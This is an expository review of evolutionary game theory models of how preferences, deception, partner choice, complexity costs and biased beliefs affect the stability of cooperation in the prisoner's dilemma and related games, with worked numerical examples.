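Visible preferences can break up a population of defectors as well as protect existing cooperation. Suppose entrants defect against the existing population and cooperate with each other. They earn 1 against the defectors, the same as the defectors earn, and 3 against each other. If they are 1 percent of the population, they average 1.02, and their advantage grows as they spread. Robson (1990) called this the secret handshake. Robson's entrants recognize each other by a signal that the others don't notice, whereas in the model of Dekel and colleagues the preferences themselves serve as the signal. The entrants don't have to like cooperation. They could be indifferent between all outcomes, since they would then have no reason to depart from this pattern.

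The same argument undermines some of the results on altruism and spite. In the example with complementary efforts, two altruists of the supposedly stable kind earned 360 each when 375 was possible. Entrants who treated the altruists as the altruists treat each other, but earned 375 among themselves, would replace them. Spiteful players, who earn less than selfish ones, are at least as vulnerable. The theorem on small distortions shows that a selfish player facing another selfish player can usually gain from some visible distortion, and the handshake removes most of the distortions that remain.

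Even a slight chance of recognition is enough. If entrants cooperate only when they see that their partner is also an entrant, two who meet can each expect a payoff of 1 + 3p − p², where p is the probability of recognition. This is more than the mutual defection payoff of 1 for any positive p, and at p = 0.1 it is 1.29. Tu and Juang likewise give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at every positive probability of seeing preferences.

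Cooperation is unstable whenever p is less than 1. Once there are any defectors, strict cooperators stop cooperating with partners whose preferences they cannot see. Forgiving cooperators continue, but an entrant can defect just rarely enough that they tolerate it. So for every p strictly between 0 and 1, this dilemma has no stable outcome in which everyone plays the same action without randomizing. Cooperation can still occur, but no such pattern can be expected to last.

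Stability can also fail because the best outcome requires the players to act differently. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, a pair would earn 7 in total when one cooperates and the other defects, but only 6 when both cooperate. Such a game has no stable state in Heller and Mohlin's model, where efficiency depends on the pair's total payoff. The problem disappears if the players first receive random, visible roles, so that both know which of them is meant to get the 7.

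Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can upset an equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that this result depends on those rare observations being perfectly accurate. If what a player sees is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable again, however often she sees it. The effect of poor visibility therefore depends on whether players see preferences rarely or unclearly.

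### Passing as a cooperator

Theories that assume opponents can see an agent's preferences face a problem if impostors can fake the visible signs, such as a blush. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, and later wrote with Robson that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Animals mimic each other and people hide their intentions, so these theories ought to explain why preferences stay visible.

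Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person has a level of cunning, and maintaining a higher level reduces fitness more. When two people of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or the two are equally cunning, both see each other's preferences.

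In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceiver can gain 2 by defecting on a cooperator (5 instead of 3). If being cunning lowers her payoff by k and lets her deceive ordinary people with probability q, she expects 3 + 2q − k in a population of cooperators, while they get 3. She does better than they do if k/q is less than 2. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest such ratio the effective cost of deception. They prove that an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is no greater than this cost, provided that players have some way of punishing, such as defection in this game. If k is 0.5 and deception works half the time, the ratio is 1 and deceivers invade. If k is 1.2 and the probability is the same, the ratio is 2.4 and cooperation survives. Nobody in the surviving population is cunning, since they would gain nothing from it.

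Defection isn't stable even when deception is easy, though. Equally cunning people still see each other's preferences, so they can use the secret handshake, and only efficient outcomes can be stable however easy it is to fool others. When the effective cost is below 2, the dilemma has no stable state. As Heller and Mohlin stress, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that equally cunning people can read each other. If they could all fool each other instead, the population would behave more like one with hidden preferences.

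People might also try to detect fakers. Heller and Mohlin mention a model by Gauer and Kuzmics (2016) in which players can make an effort to learn each other's preferences. In a simple version of the dilemma, suppose a cooperator can give up 0.1 of her payoff to find out whether her partner is a faker. If he is, she defects and gets 1 instead of 0, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 percent of people are fakers. Below that share nobody checks, and fakers spread because they earn 5 against every cooperator. If everyone checks, fakers earn only 1 and decline. The two types can coexist with 10 percent fakers and about 53 percent of cooperators checking. Everybody then averages 2.7. Most people cooperate, but never all of them, because people would stop checking if there were no fakers.

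### Choosing a partner

In the models so far, people meet at random. (If similar people meet more often than they would by chance, selfishness can lose its advantage even when preferences are hidden, as the next section explains.) In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let people choose their partners. A set of pairings is stable if no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Partners can agree beforehand how to play, and can toss a coin to decide who takes which role, but the agreement isn't binding, so each must still want to keep it when they play.

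Wang and Wu look for preferences whose holders earn at least as much as any competing type in every stable outcome, whatever each type's share of the population. This is more demanding than resisting a few entrants, because a successful type must also be able to invade when it is rare. They find two kinds of preferences that meet this standard in every game of this class, provided everyone can see everyone's preferences.

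"Morally constrained selfish" people value an outcome at their own real payoff if it makes the pair's total as high as possible, and at zero otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, they value mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting against a cooperator at zero, even though it earns them 5. Two of them can therefore trust each other to cooperate. If any of them were earning less than 3, they would leave and pair up with each other. Since no pair can earn more than 6, competitors cannot average more than 3.

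"Parochial efficient" people care about the pair's total payoff, but only when their partner is of the same type. They get nothing from any other match, so they pair with each other and play efficiently. If one partner gets the smaller share, the larger share goes to someone of the same type, so the type as a whole loses nothing.

Simpler preferences fail in some games. Two selfish people cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so they earn only 1 each. People who want the highest total payoff whoever their partner is do well in the dilemma, but Wang and Wu give another game in which the outcome with the highest total pays one partner 8 and the other 2. Someone who cares only about the total will accept the 2 indefinitely, while a morally constrained selfish partner keeps the 8.

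The two successful kinds of preferences fare differently when opponents cannot see them. People now see only each other's labels, and they know how common each type is among those who carry a given label. In one example, the best outcome gives 4 to one partner and 2 to the other, and a morally constrained selfish person is getting the 2. She would like to find another of her kind and toss a coin for the 4, which would give each of them 3 on average. But people of another type may accept her offer and then play in a way that leaves her with an average of 1. If fewer than half of those with her label share her type, she expects less than 2 from making an offer, so she stays with her current partner. A parochial person in her position values the current match at zero, so she loses nothing by making an offer that might reach one of her own kind. Wang and Wu prove that people with parochial efficient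 preferences still earn at least as much as those with any competing preferences.

This differs from the result of Dekel and colleagues because labels can come to indicate how people have behaved, even though nobody sees preferences directly. Wang and Wu suggest that people might learn from who accepts which offers and what they do afterwards. However, the model compares only the outcomes in which this sorting has finished, so it leaves out what fakers earn in the meantime and what people lose by repeatedly changing partners. In experiments going back to Ehrhart and Keser (1999), people cooperate more when they can choose their partners, because like-minded people find each other. Those experiments don't show whether the cooperators had parochial motives.

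### The cost of complicated strategies

All these models assume that people respond to what they know of the other's preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds people who choose the same action whoever they meet, so the other player's commitment doesn't affect them. In the earlier example with complementary efforts, altruism benefits the altruist because a selfish partner responds to it with more effort. A partner who always chooses 18.75, the effort that two selfish players would settle on, does not respond. The altruist then makes slightly more effort than would maximize her own payoff and gets 350.7, compared with the 351.6 a selfish player would get, while her partner's payoff rises to 358.6.

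Once such people are possible, altruism or spite is no longer the only stable result in this kind of game. A population that always plays the ordinary equilibrium can also persist, although other types that behave identically can drift in. DiGiovanni and colleagues then add a penalty for complexity, reasoning that working out a best response to another person's preferences takes more mental effort than repeating an action. In a single game, this penalty leaves only one evolutionarily stable strategy, which is to play the ordinary equilibrium action every time.

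But people play many different games in a lifetime. Someone who relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while someone who cares about others to a certain degree can use that same concern to work out what to do in any game. When DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized each game-specific rule heavily enough, their simulated populations again converged on altruistic or spiteful preferences. The penalty required and the strength of the altruism or spite depended on the mix of games.

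Complexity costs also make it harder for the secret handshake to spread. An entrant who defects against most people and cooperates with her own kind needs a more complicated strategy than someone who always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake gains her an average of 2 times the entrants' share of the population, or 0.02 if they are 1 percent. If telling people apart lowers her payoff by 0.05, the entrants fall behind unless they start as more than 2.5 percent of the population. Any fixed complexity cost, however small, stops a sufficiently rare group. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this undermines both Dekel and colleagues' conclusion that visible preferences lead to efficiency and Heller and Mohlin's version of it. Inefficient outcomes, including those produced by spite, can then persist.

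DiGiovanni and colleagues still assume that players can see each other's preferences. They defend this by citing results on repeated play, in which players who keep updating their beliefs can, under certain conditions, learn what the others want. They acknowledge that players often have reason to send false signals. Their model penalizes complicated strategies but gives players no way to fake a preference, so it cannot show whether altruism would survive both the penalty and deception.

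## Simulated agents that evolve a false picture of the game

Fakers can only exploit people who respond to visible signs of each other's preferences. Kaznatcheev and colleagues simulated agents that see no such signs, and false perceptions of the game still took over some of the populations. Each agent inherits its own idea of the payoff table and acts rationally on it, but its real payoffs determine its chances of reproducing.

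### Inheriting a payoff table

In these games, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Kaznatcheev and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. The other two payoffs are s, for cooperating with a defector, and t, for defecting on a cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if s is below 0 and t is above 1. An agent may perceive any s between −2 and 2 and any t between −1 and 3, whatever the true values are. If it perceives an s above 0 and a t below 1, cooperating seems better to it whatever its partner does.

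Each agent also estimates p, the chance that a partner will cooperate if the agent cooperates, and q, the chance that a partner will cooperate if the agent defects. It cooperates when p + (1 − p)s is greater than qt. Partners cannot react to its choice, so the true values of p and q are equal, but the agent must learn this from experience. It starts with both estimates at 1/2 and updates them by Bayes' rule. For example, an agent that has cooperated three times, and whose partner also cooperated in two of them, estimates p as (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 3/5.

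The simulation places 500 agents on a random network in which each has three neighbors. In every cycle, each agent plays with its neighbors, and 10 percent of the time it does the opposite of what it intends. Then a random 10 percent of the agents die, and the neighbors of each dead agent compete to fill its place with their offspring. A neighbor's chance of winning is proportional to its real payoff in that cycle. The offspring inherits its parent's perceived payoff table but none of its experience. With probability 0.05, a mutation shifts the perceived values by up to 0.1.

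Kaznatcheev and colleagues looked closely at two worlds, both of them true prisoner's dilemmas.

| | Friendly world | Competitive world |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of cooperation divided by its cost | 13/3 (about 4.3) | 19/9 (about 2.1) |
| True s | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| True t | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| What most agents perceived after 2,000 cycles | A game in which only cooperation is rational | A prisoner's dilemma |
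| What most agents did | Cooperated | Defected |

In the friendly world, no agent still saw the game as a prisoner's dilemma. Most agents in the competitive world still did, but a minority came to see other games, such as Hawk-Dove, in which a player's best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does.

### Cooperating with relatives

In the friendly world, an agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbors. Leaving accidents aside, it would earn 3.9 per cycle by defecting against three cooperators, compared with 3 by cooperating. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that this gain would be short-lived. Offspring live next to their parents, so neighbors tend to be relatives who perceive the same payoffs. As the defector's offspring replaced its neighbors, it would face more defectors, and against three of them it would earn nothing.

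This is assortment, the tendency of similar players to meet each other more often than they would by chance. It lets cooperators benefit from each other's help even though none of them can recognize a cooperator. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) say that cooperators prevail by clustering together. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that without some such structure, no reasonable way of representing the agents' behavior would produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

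Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The replicator equation on graphs*, calculated how much a network helps cooperation. When neighbors compete to replace an agent that has died, cooperation prevails if the benefit divided by the cost is greater than the number of neighbors each agent has. Agents in this network have three neighbors, so the ratio must exceed 3, which it does in only one of the two worlds.

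### Reasoning as if one's choice affected the partner's

Kaznatcheev and colleagues also tested quasi-magical thinking. After each interaction, an agent with this bias imagines itself in its partner's place and records its own action as if a second partner had taken it. If its partners cooperate half the time, its estimate of p approaches 3/4 and its estimate of q approaches 1/4. The gap between these estimates approaches 1/2 no matter how often partners cooperate.

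An agent that sees the true payoffs cooperates when this gap is larger than the cost divided by the benefit. So with enough experience, a biased agent cooperates whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost.

When only this bias could evolve and agents perceived the payoffs correctly, cooperation still spread in friendly worlds, but much less than when perceived payoffs could evolve. The learning rule may explain the difference. A newborn agent has p and q both at 1/2, so it defects. If its neighbors cooperate, each defection adds one real cooperator and one imaginary defector to its record, which leaves q at 1/2. It usually starts cooperating only after it cooperates by accident, which raises p to 3/4. Accidents happen in one interaction out of ten, and an average agent has only about 30 interactions in its lifetime. An agent that perceives cooperation as the better action cooperates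 from the start.

When only perceived payoffs evolved, cooperation persisted in somewhat more competitive worlds than the threshold allows. When perceived payoffs and the quasi-magical bias could both evolve, the change from cooperation to defection came closest to the predicted ratio of 3. Neither took hold in the competitive world. At that world's ratio of 2.1, the network favors defection but an experienced agent with the bias would cooperate, so selection should work against the bias.

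### Homo moralis

When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, evolution leads back to selfish play. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) studied the case where preferences are still hidden but similar people tend to meet. They measured this tendency, called assortment, by the chance that a member of a very rare type meets someone of the same type. This index is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

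They found that evolution favors people with the following perceived payoff, whom they call homo moralis:

U(x, y) = (1 − k)P(x, y) + kP(x, x)

Here x is the person's own strategy, y is her partner's, and P is the real payoff. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. Alger and Weibull compare it to Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. The stable weight k equals the index of assortment.

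Under this formula, homo moralis acts as if her partner would copy her with probability k. An experienced quasi-magical agent therefore acts like homo moralis with k = 1/2. But homo moralis need not believe anything false, since she can know that her partner chooses independently and still care what would happen if he made the same choice as her.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an index of 1/2, selfish people all defect and earn 1 each. A few newcomers who always cooperate would meet defectors half the time and each other half the time. They would average 1.5, so they would spread. In a population of homo moralis with a k of 1/2, everyone cooperates two thirds of the time and earns about 2.56. The table shows what a few newcomers would earn in that population.

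| Newcomers' strategy | Against the existing population | Against each other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.67 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Cooperate two thirds of the time | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Newcomers can do no better than copy the people already there. The main idea of the proof is that the average payoff of rare newcomers has the same formula as the perceived payoff of homo moralis, so the choice homo moralis makes already maximizes it. In this game, people with a k of 1/4 or less always defect, those with a k of 2/3 or more always cooperate, and those in between cooperate with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k).

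Alger and Weibull calculate the index for several ways people might meet. It is 1/2 for full siblings who each take their values from one parent at random, and 1/4 for half-siblings. If full siblings take their values from a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise from a random adult, the index falls to 0.32. For hunters who learn their values in their home village, the index is the share who stay there to hunt. If people act in several settings, the theory predicts a different k for each, so the same person could be quite moral within the family and selfish in a large market. But Wang and Wu point out that the theory takes the index as given.

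An altruist who gives her partner's payoff half the weight of her own would also cooperate two thirds of the time in the game above. But *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) shows that altruists and Homo moralis can behave differently in a stag hunt. Suppose that hunting hare always pays 1, and hunting stag pays 3 if both partners do it and 0 otherwise. If everyone hunts hare, an altruist has no reason to switch, since hunting stag alone would lower her own payoff by 1 and help nobody. Homo moralis with a k of 1/2 values hunting stag at half of 0 plus half of 3, or 1.5, so she switches. With an index of 1/2, newcomers who always hunt stag would also average 1.5, so they could displace the altruists.

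Alger also combines assortment with visible preferences, which may be realistic for relatives who have known each other for years. Commitment then has an effect as well as assortment, so the stable degree of altruism is higher than the index if each person's effort encourages the other's, and lower if it discourages the other's.

### Does the false table do the work?

Ohtsuki and Nowak's threshold comes from a model in which agents inherit a fixed action and perceive nothing. Agents that always cooperate should therefore also spread in the friendly world, so cooperation there does not require misperception.

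Their method makes the comparison more exact by representing the network's effect as a correction to the payoffs, which lets them treat the population as if its members met at random. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) gives the formula. For three neighbors and the payoffs used here, the correction is 1 + (s − t)/4, which is added to s and subtracted from t.

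| | True s and t | Correction | Corrected s and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly world | −0.3 and 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Competitive world | −0.9 and 1.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 and 1.6 |

In the corrected version of the friendly world, only cooperation is rational, and most agents there came to perceive it that way. The competitive world is still a prisoner's dilemma after the correction, and most agents there perceived one. So the false payoff table largely reflects what the network already favors. It is wrong about what an agent will earn from its next interaction, but it points to the action that helps the agent's descendants.

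The record is crude because selection affects perceptions only through the actions they cause. An agent that perceives an s of 0.3 and a t of 0.7 cooperates, and so does one that perceives 1.5 and −0.5. Homo moralis would also cooperate, while seeing the payoffs correctly. On this network, cooperation is advantageous when the cost is less than a third of the benefit, as it would be with an index of 1/3. With a k of 1/3 in the friendly world, she would value cooperating with a defector at 0.13 and defecting on a cooperator at 0.87, so cooperation would be her best action.

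The simulated agents need the false table to cooperate because they must choose whichever action seems to have the higher payoff. The table lasts because they learn about their partners but, unlike Andreoni's confused subjects, never see their actual payoffs. The only sign that the table has its own effect on cooperation is that it sustained cooperation slightly beyond the threshold predicted by the formula. But the formula assumes a very large population in which the game only slightly affects reproduction, so this could also be an error in the prediction.

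The result also depends on the order of births and deaths. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* that structure can favor cooperation if a death comes first and neighbors compete for the empty place, but never if an agent reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbor. With births first, the correction for three neighbors is 1 + s − t. In the friendly world this is −0.6, which turns the payoffs into −0.9 and 1.9, the true payoffs of the competitive world. Nature follows neither order strictly, as Zukewich and colleagues note, so a conclusion that depends on the order is fragile.

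Kaznatcheev and colleagues suggest testing whether people misperceive games more in friendly settings than in competitive ones. Network experiments give some reason to doubt that the model applies to people. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) report in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* that people who played the prisoner's dilemma on different networks ignored their neighbors' payoffs, and that the network made no difference to the outcome. In Cimini and Sánchez's own simulations, networks also did not help cooperation when players ignored how well their neighbors did. These findings count against the idea that people learn to cooperate by imitating successful neighbors, but we can infer little from them about dispositions people might have inherited.

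*The evolution of misbelief* sets a stricter standard for calling a false belief adaptive. The belief must be an actual belief rather than a sensible way of acting that requires none, and it must be useful in itself rather than just a by-product of a useful system. Kaznatcheev and colleagues' agents could hardly meet the first condition, since their perceived payoff tables only select actions. Among the possible human examples it surveys, the article accepts only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of oneself.

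### Players who misjudge their own success

In *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) simulated players with this kind of illusion. The players occupy a square grid, and each repeats the same action until it copies a neighbor. A player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, slightly more for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Players are more likely to copy a neighbor who seems to be doing better. Overconfident players overestimate their own payoff by a fixed percentage, and underconfident players underestimate it.

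Suppose that defecting on a cooperator yields a payoff of 1.1 and that overconfident players overestimate their payoffs by 20 percent. A cooperator earning 3 next to a defector earning 3.3 would copy the defector with probability 0.95 if it judged its own payoff correctly. An overconfident cooperator overestimates its payoff as 3.6, and the probability drops to 0.05. Overconfidence has much less effect on a defector earning 2.2 next to a cooperator earning 3, which copies the cooperator almost certainly if it judges correctly and with probability 0.97 if it is overconfident. Overconfidence therefore makes cooperators much less likely to switch when they are slightly behind, but barely changes how often defectors switch when they are far behind.

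With these values, cooperators who judged their payoffs correctly died out among similar defectors, while overconfident cooperators survived in compact clusters. Underconfidence increased cooperation less. It makes players copy others so readily that the others' success matters less, which weakens the defectors' advantage. Moderate errors helped most, and players who greatly overestimated their payoffs stopped changing strategy. When players met at random, neither error made a difference and defectors always won.

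Overconfident players eventually took over the grid, but for a less interesting reason than the misperceiving agents in the friendly world. Szolnoki and Chen say that overconfident players are reluctant to copy anyone, so they tend to stay overconfident. These players can spread without earning more than others.

Even errors with no consistent direction can help agents cooperate. In *Strategy equilibrium in dilemma games with off-diagonal payoff perturbations*, Amaral and Javarone (2020) added random amounts, averaging zero, to the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects. Without this noise, cooperation on their grid died out when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was 1.04. Fluctuations of up to 0.05 either way prevented this, and fluctuations of up to 0.2 raised cooperation to as much as 40 percent. But when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was lower than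 the payoff for mutual cooperation, noise made cooperation less common. An increase in cooperation therefore does not by itself show that a systematic bias caused it.

### When agents can recognize altruists

Structure matters much less once agents can see each other's preferences. In Salahshour and Couzin (2025), *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, each of 10,000 agents inherits a weight between 0 and 1 for its partner's payoff and puts the rest on its own. The agents all start out selfish. They see each other's weights and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it, but reproduce according to their real payoffs.

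Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4.5 and the other payoffs are still 5, 1 and 0. An agent that puts a weight of 0.85 on its own payoff and 0.15 on its partner's values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.5 and defecting at 4.25. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.75 and defecting at 1. It therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, although nobody programmed it to reciprocate. Agents like this limit the spread of selfish ones, but they sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so agents that always cooperate gradually replace them. Selfish agents then spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, and the cycle begins again.

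Cooperation evolved only when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4. If that payoff is 3, as in the usual example, no weight produces this kind of reciprocity. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, and selfish agents win.

The results were nearly the same whether the agents met at random or lived on a grid. Salahshour and Couzin also found that their agents cooperated under a wider range of conditions than agents with fixed actions did on a grid. They concede that this comparison is uneven, because only their own agents could recognize whom they were dealing with.

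## Optimism about the other player

Players can also know exactly what every outcome is worth to them but misjudge what the other player will do. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, asked when such a misjudgment can last. In their model, a bias is a rule that maps the other player's actual behavior to the biased player's belief about it. For example, a shopkeeper might always expect her rival to charge a dollar more than he does.

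In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player does what is best given her own biased belief, and neither would get a higher real payoff by having a different bias. The second condition takes into account how the other player would respond to the change, just as rival firms responded to a manager's new contract.

### Expecting a rival to charge more

In the price market described earlier, a firm does best to charge 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If it overestimates its rival's price by 1.09, it adds about 0.27 to its own price, just as it would if it imagined a cost of about 0.55 per unit. When both firms have this bias, each charges about 4.36 and believes that the other charges about 5.45. Each earns about 33.3, compared with 32 if neither were biased. This is the only bias of constant size that both firms can have in equilibrium.

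Biases that vary with the rival's price can support other outcomes. Heller and Winter's own example has a shop at each end of a street, and each customer buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper, counting the cost of getting there. Shopkeepers with accurate beliefs charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. If each instead believes that the other charges 1 less than twice the real price, her best price always equals the other's real price. Both can then charge 2, believing that the other charges 3, and earn 1 each. If one of them corrected her belief, she would cut her price, but the other would match every cut until both were back at 1. Heller and Winter describe such outcomes as better for social welfare, but they count only the firms' profits. The whole gain comes from customers, who buy as many items as before at a higher price.

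### Strict and loose definitions

After a player changes her bias, the new game can have several equilibria, and the theory's predictions depend on which ones count when judging whether she gained from the change. Under the loosest definition, a bias is stable if a player who abandons it does no better in at least one of these equilibria. Heller and Winter show that this definition allows almost any outcome in many games.

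In the earlier stag hunt, for example, hare always yields 1, and stag yields 3 if both players hunt it and 0 otherwise. A player who believes, whatever happens, that her partner hunts stag a third of the time expects 1 from either action. She could therefore hunt stag 60 percent of the time with most partners and always hunt hare with anyone who has changed their bias. This threat would deter partners from changing their biases, even though she believes that they all behave identically.

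Heller and Winter's main definition excludes reactions to changes that a player cannot perceive. It also requires beliefs to move in the right direction, so a player never thinks that a rival who raised his price has lowered it. In the strictest version, a player who changes his bias must not gain in any of the possible equilibria.

### When optimism is stable

With strategic complements, the main definition implies that players are optimistic, except possibly when they choose the highest or lowest action. An optimist chooses a higher action, the other player responds with a higher one, and the optimist benefits. Neither player chooses less than in the worst Nash equilibrium, so in the price market neither firm charges less than 4. But players can remain in any Nash equilibrium, including the worst, if each expects the other to stay there and ignores signs to the contrary.

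Optimism is also stable with strategic substitutes, but there it makes both players worse off if they share it. In the quantity market, an optimistic firm underestimates its rival's output. If each firm underestimates by 6 units, each makes 12 units and earns 72, as when both managers underrated cost by 6. The firms cannot both make fewer than 10 units in a biased-belief equilibrium, which rules out the most profitable outcome, 7.5 units each. A firm making 7.5 units could gain by correcting its belief and making more, and a rival that noticed would, if anything, cut its own output.

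Pessimism is stable in a rarer class of games, where the first player wants to match an increase in the second's action, while the second wants to offset an increase in the first's. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if they match and loses 1 if they differ, and whenever either chooses heads, the other gets an extra 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time and average 1.5. Now suppose both choose heads 80 percent of the time, but each believes that the other does so only half the time. Heads and tails seem equally good to both of them, so they have no reason to change, and the first averages 2.76 and the second 2.04. If the first player learned how often the second really chooses heads and so always chose heads, the second would notice the increase and switch to tails.

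### Why optimism cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no belief about what the partner will do makes cooperation worthwhile. Optimism even makes defecting more attractive, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Heller and Winter prove that if either player has a strictly dominant action, every biased-belief equilibrium leads to a Nash equilibrium of the real game. A player will cooperate only if she misperceives the payoffs or thinks that her choice affects her partner's, as in quasi-magical thinking.

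In the stag hunt, a player should hunt stag whenever she thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to do so. Suppose two players who would otherwise hunt hare each put this chance at one half, for no good reason. Both hunt stag and earn 3, and each learns that she had underestimated the chance that the other would hunt stag. Their optimism comes true, unlike the firms' optimism about each other's prices.

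Beliefs can matter if the dilemma is changed slightly. In an online appendix, Heller and Winter add a third action, withdrawing, which leaves both players with 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator earns the defector 11. A player who thinks her partner is about to withdraw expects 0 whatever she does, so she may as well cooperate. Two players who mistake cooperation for withdrawal, but still recognize defection and respond in kind, can therefore earn 10 each. This relies on an exact tie, because both would defect if defecting on someone who withdraws earned even slightly more than 0. It also needs a belief that moves in the wrong direction, which the main definition excludes.

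### Beliefs about altruism

Beliefs matter again when players care about each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives each player a private degree of altruism, the value she puts on a unit of her partner's payoff compared with a unit of her own. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 2, and cooperating with a defector −2. A player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q cooperates if her altruism is at least (2 − q)/(2 + q). This cutoff falls from 1 when she is sure that he will defect to 1/3 when she is sure that he will cooperate, so a player whose altruism is below 1/3 defects however optimistic she is.

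Suppose people's altruism is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and everyone knows this. If they all expect cooperation, they all cooperate, and the same is true of defection, so either expectation turns out to be correct. Universal defection is unstable, though, because if people expected 10 percent of others to cooperate, about 14 percent would. If expectations then followed behavior, cooperation would spread to everyone.

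Optimism helps here because a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting on a cooperator. But with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is larger than the loss. The cutoff is 1/4 for a player who expects defection and 2/3 for one who expects cooperation, so optimism makes cooperation less likely.

Hashidate also argues that cooperation based on beliefs is fragile, because a player who doubts her own belief will act as if others were less altruistic than she thinks. In a numerical example, she initially believes that 64.3 percent of partners are altruistic enough to support cooperation. With a confidence level of 20, she acts as if the figure were 57 percent, and with a level of 5, 35.8 percent. It falls below half, and cooperation fails, when her confidence drops below about 10.28. (The scale has no natural unit.)

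But this example uses payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, where the temptation is again larger than the risk. Hashidate's cutoff formula implies that in such a game, a player who doubts that her partner will cooperate should be more willing to cooperate herself. The calculation instead uses what Hashidate calls an approximation, which ignores the partner's own response. The argument works better in the earlier example, where a player with an altruism of 0.5 cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. A little doubt could therefore change her decision.

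Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) in which cooperation rose from 23 to 34, 51 and 60 percent as the payoff for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. Selfish players would have defected however optimistic they were. The experiment can't show whether expectations alone can switch a group between cooperation and defection, because the risk wasn't larger than the temptation in any of the four games.

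### Why experience may not correct the error

Players who observe each other's behavior may notice that their beliefs are wrong. Heller and Winter argue that learning corrects these beliefs when the evidence is decisive or the error hurts the person who makes it. But when an error benefits that person by changing how others behave, learning can reinforce it. People may also avoid sources that would correct them, or hold to an ideology that implies the error.

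Their appendix considers what happens to someone who judges others' effort accurately when everyone else overestimates it. Two partners each choose an effort from 0 to 1. Suppose each earns the most by matching 80 percent of the other's effort, so accurate partners end up making none. If everyone overestimates others' effort by a quarter, both can make an effort of 0.8 and earn 0.24. An accurate newcomer cuts her effort to 0.64 and at first earns more, 0.256. But her partners mistake 0.64 for 0.8 and cut their own effort to 0.64. She then cuts hers again, and everyone's effort drifts toward zero. People who later choose someone successful to imitate will copy the biased majority. This explains how a population could keep the bias, but not why someone who sees an effort of 0.8 every day continues to believe it is 1.

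Others also have to notice the bias at least some of the time. Suppose a stubborn firm in the quantity market faces an accurate rival. If the rival never notices a change in the firm's bias, the firm does best with an accurate belief, making 10 units and earning 100. If the rival notices half the time, the firm does best to believe that the rival will make only 6 units. It then makes 12 units and earns 108. If the rival always notices, the firm does best to expect no output from the rival. It then makes 15 units and earns 112.5. Heller and Winter's results on whether stable biases are optimistic or pessimistic hold at every level of visibility, but their proof that the full range of outcomes can occur requires visibility close to 1.

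*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) explains how people can learn from experience and stay wrong. Its agents fit a model to what they observe, but the model doesn't allow for the true relationship. Suppose a firm in the quantity market is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. The firm makes 15 units, its rival makes 7.5, and the margin is 7.5. The firm therefore concludes that the margin would be 18.75 if nobody produced anything, although it would really be 30. Its model then predicts a margin of 18.75 − 0.5 × 22.5 = 7.5, which matches what it observes. The firm earns 112.5 and sees nothing that contradicts its belief. Varying its output would reveal the error, but the firm has no reason to experiment because it feels certain.

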